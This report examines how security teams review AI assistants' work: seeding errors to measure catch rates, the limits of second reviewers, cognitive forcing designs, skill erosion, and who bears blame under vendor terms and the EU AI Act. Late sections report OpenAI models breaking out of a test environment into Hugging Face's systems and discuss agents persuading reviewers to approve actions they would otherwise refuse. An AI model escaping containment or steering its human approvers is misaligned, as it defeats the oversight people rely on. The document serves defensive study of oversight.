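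Banstola and colleagues see the discovery of the invented address as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. The discovery is encouraging, but nobody searched the other reports for inventions that analysts had missed. The researchers suggest having independent analysts redo some cases, which would be a good start. Even so, if only five of the 108 drafts turned out to be seriously wrong, the catch rate would be based on just those five.

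The researchers also mention that the assistant wasn't an official tool, so analysts used it at their own risk and had reason to be careful. They may be less careful if management approves it. By the last two weeks, the analyst who had used it most was already saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

### Measuring a team's own catch rate

A team can measure its reviewers' catch rate faster by seeding errors, which means deliberately placing known mistakes in the assistant's outputs. For example, if the team plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 35, the catch rate is 70%.

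Another 50 errors would probably give a slightly different result, so the team also needs a margin of error. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed catch rate (0.70), n is the number of seeded errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 56% to 81%.

That range is wide, but it may be narrow enough to decide whether to keep the approval step. In the earlier account-disabling example, approval was worth its cost if reviewers caught more than about 12% of the errors. Each approval would have a net value of about $262 at a catch rate of 56% and about $412 at 81%, so the team should keep the step either way.

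Finding out whether reviewers have improved takes far more errors. If they caught 40 of the next 50, the new interval would be about 67% to 89%, which overlaps heavily with the old one. To reliably detect a true rise from 70% to 80%, the team would need nearly 300 seeded errors before the change and as many after it. The formula also assumes that decisions are independent. If five people reviewed ten errors each and one of them missed all ten, the result would reflect that person more than the team, and the interval would understate the uncertainty.

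Reviewers should also see correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. Along with the catch rate, the team should report the share of correct outputs that reviewers rejected. It also has to define "caught" in advance. A reviewer who sends back a report because of a spelling mistake, without noticing that the report names the wrong computer, hasn't caught the error.

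An average catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulated drug administration with planted hazards. Only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy to the drug, while 95% drew up the correct volume. A SOC's reviewers might likewise notice nearly every wrong date but few missing accounts. To find out, the SOC would need to test them on enough errors of each kind, since catching seven out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate of about 40% to 89%.

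#### Keeping the errors realistic

The best source of wrong explanations for testing reviewers is the assistant's own past mistakes, with the names and dates changed. The next best is Bono's method of taking a real case, reversing the verdict and borrowing the reasons from a similar case. If a person writes a wrong explanation from scratch, reviewers may recognize it as a test from clues such as a different tone or a detail that the assistant never includes.

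The planted errors need to include missing facts too. The team can take an old incident in which an intruder stole two accounts, remove the second account from the draft and leave it in the logs. Reviewers can then find the omission, but only if they search the logs.

Before the test, a colleague who won't take part can try to pick out the seeded items from a mix of seeded and ordinary ones. If the colleague does much better than chance, the reviewers probably will too.

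Choosing how often to seed errors is harder. People miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, which researchers on medical and baggage screening call the low-prevalence effect. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time and the team seeds errors at that rate, 50 seeded errors require 5,000 reviews, or 200 days at 25 approvals a day. Seeding one item in 20 cuts this to 40 days, but reviewers who see mistakes that often are likely to be more alert, so a 70% catch rate is then best treated as an optimistic estimate.

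The team should repeat the test after the assistant improves. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, more accurate automation makes people less likely to notice when it fails. The improvement can still reduce the number of errors that get past review. If an assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the catch rate falls from 70% to 40%, the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through drops from 3% to 1.2%.

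Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because it helps keep reviewers alert. Cymek (2024) explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that airport scanners insert fake weapons into X-ray images partly for this reason. A team that stops seeding after a good result can't assume that the catch rate will last.

#### Keeping the errors out of live systems

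The simplest way to test reviewers is in a separate workspace with copies of old cases and no connection to live accounts or firewalls. If a reviewer approves a planted request to disable the payroll account, the account stays active. The drawback is that reviewers know they are being tested.

Seeds in the normal queue give a more realistic result but need stronger safeguards. The approval button for a seeded item should run a program that only records the answer. The simulated action should also name a dummy account, in case that program fails. One person outside the review team should hold the list of seeds, be reachable during every shift and be able to withdraw them all if a real attack begins.

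A false "harmless" verdict planted to test reviewers should never go on a current alert, because the reviewer might accept it and leave a real attack uninvestigated. It can safely go on a copy of an attack that the team has already dealt with, as long as analysts learn that the alert is a test before they start calling users or warning other departments.

A seeded false report might end up in a handover note, a customer's monthly statistics or the past cases that the assistant consults. The team should reveal each seed as soon as the reviewer decides, then remove it from the case system and confirm that no copies remain.

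### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, the pair will miss 9% (0.30 × 0.30) and catch 91% only if they work completely independently, which people rarely do. Cymek gives the same calculation and the same caveat.

The errors that the first reviewer missed are also likely to be harder than average. If the second reviewer misses 60% of them, 18% of all errors remain (0.30 × 0.60). The pair catches 82%, so the second reviewer adds 12 percentage points instead of 21.

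Reviewers can miss the same errors even when they are diligent and never speak to each other. Suppose half the errors are so obvious that everyone catches them, and half are so subtle that any reviewer would miss 60% of them. Each reviewer misses 30% of all errors. But every error the first reviewer misses is subtle, so the second misses 60% of those. After a third reviewer, about 11% of all errors would still remain, while multiplying the three 30% miss rates predicts less than 3%.

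Knowing about another reviewer's work can change how hard people look. In two experiments, Cymek had people search medical-style images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first one's marks, she found no sign that either inspector made less effort. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they searched for less time. In both cases, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

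In Skitka's flight simulation, pairs did no better than individuals. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, and a colleague who approves a workflow usually has other work too.

Independent checks are hard to maintain. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* includes an observational study of a children's hospital whose policy required two nurses to check most medicines independently. Nurses did so for 1.0% of the 3,563 doses that required it. For 92.5%, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second nurse's check, and for the rest the check was incomplete or missing. A second reviewer in a SOC receives the same kind of information when a ticket already shows a colleague's approval.

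A team can measure how often two reviewers miss the same errors by giving its 50 seeded errors to a second person, who doesn't see the first person's answers. If the first person missed 15 and the second missed nine of those, 18% of the 50 errors got past both. This rate is for two separate reviews, and it may be higher if the second person normally sees the first person's decision.

### What review time and rejection rates show

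Approval software can record how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected the assistant's work. These records are easy to collect and can reveal some bad reviews.

A very short review time can show that the reviewer didn't read the text, as when someone approves a 400-word summary after four seconds. A longer time is much weaker evidence that they did read it, because the clock keeps running when they are interrupted or go home. For this reason, the times Banstola and colleagues recorded between analysts loading a case into the assistant and closing it ranged from about two minutes to roughly five days.

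Reviewers who pay attention may still miss errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that reveals an error and still make it. Time spent doesn't always indicate how well people review, either. In Cymek's experiment, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks searched for less time than those who couldn't, but found about as many targets. Bono detected no difference in total time between analysts with and without the agent, although those with it missed far more of the dismissed attacks.

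If a team knows how often the assistant is wrong, it can use the rejection rate to set an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose 3% of the assistant's proposed actions were wrong in a shadow trial, and reviewers reject 1% of all proposed actions. Even if every rejection is correct, they catch only a third of the errors. At that error rate, the chance that 200 actions are all correct is about 0.2%, so a reviewer who has rejected none of 200 has almost certainly approved some wrong ones.

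A high rejection rate is harder to interpret. In Bono's experiment, the agent called 20 emails in each queue harmless and was wrong about one. Analysts overruled 14% of the correct verdicts and 54% of the wrong ones, which comes to about three rejections per queue, or 16%. More than four in five of those rejections were mistakes, so a rejection rate of 16% doesn't prove that analysts are reviewing carefully.

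## Making review more reliable and assigning responsibility

Bono's analysts and Anthropic's testers missed errors within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem also grows over months, because supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. If they are right, a team that measures a 70% catch rate this year can't assume the same rate next year, even with the same staff and assistant.

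### How supervising could weaken the supervisor

The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation." When a machine takes over the routine part of a job, the operator only has to step in when the machine fails. But the routine work kept the operator in practice and aware of what was going on. As the machine becomes able to do more, the operator becomes less prepared for the rare cases that need a person.

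A SOC analyst who investigates 30 alerts a day by hand learns which sign-ins are normal for the finance department. Once an assistant does the investigating, the analyst mostly reads conclusions and gets less of the experience needed to notice a wrong one. Analysts hired after the SOC adopts the assistant may never get that experience.

Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse than older automation did. An agent produces plans, searches and results faster than anyone can read them, so the overseer skims. Developers may also treat approvals as a sign of quality when they train or evaluate a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could unintentionally favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

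### What researchers have measured

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiments. They cite an observational study that raised concern that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI, and another study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity. The colonoscopy study is the closer match, because looking for abnormalities on a screen resembles looking for attacks among alerts, but an observational study can't rule out other causes. Brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone can find a mistake in a report. Some of their other evidence comes from blog posts and an anonymous forum post by people who find supervising agents tedious.

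Experiments show that people miss more errors when an automated aid gives them a wrong answer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers did better than beginners, which is some evidence that skill at the underlying task also helps. The claim that months of supervising agents makes reviewers catch a smaller share of errors is a hypothesis inferred from findings like these. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop a potential one, and they describe no study that tested the same overseers of AI agents before and after such a period.

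The inference is plausible enough to justify a simple test. A team could give its analysts a set of old cases to investigate without the assistant, then a similar set six months later. If their accuracy falls during a shift and recovers the next morning, they are tired and need shorter sessions. If it is still lower after a week's vacation, they are probably losing skill, which breaks won't fix.

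### Objections to the argument

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

Hahn and colleagues placed two researchers in a multinational company's SOC for six months, where they built AI tools with the staff. The analysts went from skepticism to sustained use. This is some evidence that people can get used to a tool, but using an assistant every day may not make them better at catching its mistakes.

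To improve at that, people probably need to find out what they missed, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did between rounds. An analyst who closes a real attack as harmless may never learn of the mistake. A team that expects its analysts to adapt therefore has to give them that feedback itself, for example by telling them which seeded errors they missed.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem. They answer that explanations take attention to read, can be wrong, and can bias the reader toward the system's conclusion. An interface also can't shorten a shift or give a reviewer expertise. They are right, but they understate the case for starting with tools. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best display more than halved approvals of unsafe requests. Nobody has shown an effect of that size for rotating staff or giving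 them unaided practice with AI agents.

The last objection is that progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will remove the need for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that safety rules require oversight now, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They also doubt that training on human ratings can fix the problem if the raters prefer fluent and agreeable answers. Their reply is convincing for a SOC, where an aligned assistant can still disable the payroll account because it has no information about what the account does.

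Their reply is weaker against the narrower claim that another model may already review some actions better than a person does. Claude Code's auto mode blocked more than six times as many of the planted dangerous commands as the paid testers refused. Where the gap is that large, a person's time would be better spent setting limits and investigating samples than approving each action.

### Making people think first

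One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the assistant's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows the results for picking the ingredient.

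| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI to mislead them, and overall accuracy did not rise. Based on the figures, participants with the forcing designs appear to have done slightly worse when the AI was right, by very roughly five percentage points. That trade is attractive if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a correct one, as it often does when an assistant dismisses an attack.

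The benefit also depended on the measure. When Buçinca and colleagues counted how often participants copied the AI's whole wrong answer, including the replacement, the drop from 30% to 26% could have been due to chance. The three forcing designs showed no significant difference, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

The experiment also provided evidence that people may dislike what reduces their over-reliance. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) and were slightly less keen to use them often, though the second difference was not significant. The stronger evidence is that participants who liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. This correlation is a reason to be suspicious of satisfaction surveys, but it doesn't prove that every effective check annoys people.

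*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts on plans closer to those that Microsoft's playbook generator proposes. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompts.

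People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and people who considered "what if" questions accepted the most. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people given no prompts. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the tasks and differences among participants, the assumptions group instead had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no prompts. The study is therefore poor evidence that a SOC should add such questions to its approval screens.

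Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it had no significant effect on over-reliance. In separate interviews, the prompts led people to look at plan steps and source material they had skipped. That seems useful, but a team that adds a prompt should test whether its analysts catch a larger share of errors with it, because they could prefer the wrong design.

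For security alerts, Bono's experiment gives a better reason to hide the assistant's verdict at first, since analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict were much more likely to miss the attack. But an analyst who reaches an independent verdict on every alert does most of the work the assistant was supposed to save.

Judging only a sample of alerts without the assistant's help would take less time than judging all of them that way. At 100 alerts a day and ten minutes per investigation, a sample of one in ten would take 100 minutes a day. The team would also get a record of independent verdicts to compare with the assistant's. When an analyst abandons their first verdict after seeing the assistant's, a colleague could review the case, since some of those first verdicts will have been right.

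### Changing the work around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues also propose reviewing related changes as one batch. This makes sense for drafts, because some faults are visible only across several steps. A reviewer who sees that one edit removes an account check and another adds permission to disable accounts is more likely to notice the danger than someone who approves the two edits on different days. Mitchell and colleagues don't test batching, and a reviewer could easily approve a large batch with one careless click. Batching is also a poor fit for urgent actions, since an intruder keeps working while the batch fills up.

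Automatic checks have stronger support, because Barbieri and colleagues tested their rule checker on response plans for real SOC incidents. A program can check that an account isn't on the protected list, that a required approval comes before the action and that every branch opens a ticket. It checks every playbook equally thoroughly, so the reviewer can concentrate on questions that need judgment, such as whether the protected list leaves out an important account. The approval screen should name the checks, because a reviewer who sees only "passed" could assume that the program had also checked the list for missing accounts.

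Separating the author from the approver helps because the author may have a stake in the approval. An engineer who has promised a working playbook by Friday, for example, has a reason to review it less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit from an approval. But separation adds much less protection against honest mistakes if the second person relies on the first, as nearly all the nurses in the double-checking study did.

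The case for rotating reviewers rests on research into attention and on practice in other fields, such as the legal limits on airline pilots' duty hours. The drop in refusals late in Anthropic's test sessions would also support short approval shifts, if fatigue caused it. In a SOC, an approver who takes over during an incident doesn't know what happened earlier. Changing approvers between incidents avoids most of this problem.

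Regular unaided practice is the most direct response to Bainbridge's concern that supervision erodes skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, but they don't test whether this preserves the ability to oversee agents. Still, practice would take a modest amount of time. If 20 analysts each spent half a day a month on old incidents, the total would be 80 hours a month. Practice would also prepare them to work when the assistant is unavailable, whether or not supervision erodes skill.

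The team could also track whether reviewers still ask for more information as the stakes rise, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, if managers reward analysts for opening the logs, some will open them without reading them. Using the results to schedule breaks and training, rather than in performance reviews, would reduce this incentive.

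### Who answers for an approved mistake

If the playbook that confused john.doe@contoso.com with john.doe disabled the payroll account on payday, the reviewer who approved the code would appear responsible in the log. But other people would have made decisions that mattered at least as much. It would be fair to divide responsibility according to what each person could have known and changed.

| Decision | Who made it | What they should answer for |
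|---|---|---|
| Sell a generator that doesn't validate its code | Vendor | Telling customers how often it makes mistakes, and making those mistakes easy to find |
| Let playbooks disable accounts without a pause | Head of the SOC | Whether the likely harm justified it, and whether reviewers had enough time |
| Approve the code | Reviewer | Carrying out the agreed checks, including a test with a protected account |
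| Activate it under a broad rule | Author of the rule | How many accounts the mistake reached |

Vendor documents give the customer most of the responsibility. In its application card for Sentinel, Microsoft calls responsible AI a shared commitment but describes the customer's analysts as the "ultimate decision-makers" and tells users to verify the output. It also leaves customers to work out their own legal obligations. Splunk states that a person should review its security assistant's results for accuracy and fairness before using them.

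A vendor can reasonably expect customers to do some checking, since only the customer knows details such as which account runs payroll. But a customer can't fix the model or find out how often it fails for other customers. A warning to check the output is also easy for the vendor to add, whether or not a typical analyst could find the mistake. Legal liability depends on the contract and local law, so a customer should negotiate error reporting and support for investigations before it needs them.

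### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the article, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and intervene or override it. Under this standard, a provider could not meet its duty just by telling customers to check everything. If an approval screen hid which account the system was about to disable, the provider would have to fix the screen.

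The article is still hard to satisfy. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision. The students in Skitka's study knew their automated aid made mistakes but still followed most of its wrong instructions, so awareness of automation bias may not be enough.

Most assistants in a SOC probably fall outside Article 14. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as a water or electricity supply, but its recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. Some uses of security products could still count as high-risk, such as scoring staff as possible insider threats or grading analysts on their approvals, because the Act also lists systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behavior or performance.

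Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for these listed uses were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027. A company with a tool in one of these categories should confirm which date is in force. For other companies, the article is still a useful standard to include in a purchasing contract.

### Guidance from national cybersecurity agencies

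Advice from government agencies applies to security assistants more directly. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on May 1 with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells organizations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs should wait for human review, which makes sense because an investigator may need those logs to find out what the agent did.

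The agencies also want organizations to assign responsibility for errors clearly and to state in their policies who owns the risk. They describe a case where several agents share a task, the result is wrong, and nobody can tell from scattered logs which agent or design choice caused it. If a company waits until then to decide who is responsible, it will probably choose the person whose name is in the log.

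Another recommendation is to test whether an agent can get around safeguards, including human approval. A SOC could check whether an agent's explanation persuades analysts to approve an action they would otherwise refuse. This goes further than most advice to keep a human in the loop, because it accounts for human approval failing.

The joint guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but vendors already sell agents that act on their own to contain identity threats. Taken literally, the advice would rule out many of the uses that make these products attractive during an attack. The guidance also leaves each organization to classify its own actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so two companies could follow it and reach different decisions about disabling an account.

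In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed AI agents again after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test. The agency still expects agents to be a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses, setting clear approval points for higher-risk activities, and making sure people can review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary. A SOC can apply this advice more easily than a blanket limit to low-risk tasks, because the team can give an agent more freedom as evidence accumulates.

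### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong people

Requiring human approval may do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in areas such as policing, sentencing and child welfare. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies require. People follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, and explanations often don't help. He also argues that the policies make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and when it fails, shift the blame to the person who was supposed to catch its errors.

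His clearest example is from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to use a system with that error rate.

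A security vendor can claim both that its assistant outperforms analysts and that analysts will catch its mistakes, a pair of claims that Green criticizes in government. Both can be true if the assistant and the analysts make different kinds of mistakes, but the vendor should have to show that they do. Green advises organizations to improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides before anyone will trust it.

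The best reply is that bad reviewers can still be worth having when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. When Bono's analysts overruled "harmless" verdicts, they wrongly flagged about five harmless emails for every attack they caught, which fits Green's account. Those overrides still did more good than harm, before counting the analysts' time, if a missed attack is more than five times as damaging as a false alarm, and for many organizations it is far more damaging than that.

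Security analysts can also check facts that Green's judges could not. An analyst who doubts an alert can call the account's owner, while a judge cannot check in advance whether a defendant will be arrested again. Green's evidence is also mixed. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision first can improve results. He says it is an open empirical question how much such changes can help.

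This reply answers the claim that review is useless, but not the complaint about blame. Green points out that even reliable oversight would let leaders and vendors escape responsibility for their own choices. If a manager sends one analyst 247 approval requests a day and the analyst misses a bad one, disciplining the analyst does not reduce the workload for the next person. The manager should have to show what share of bad requests the team catches at that workload, and should answer for relying on that rate.
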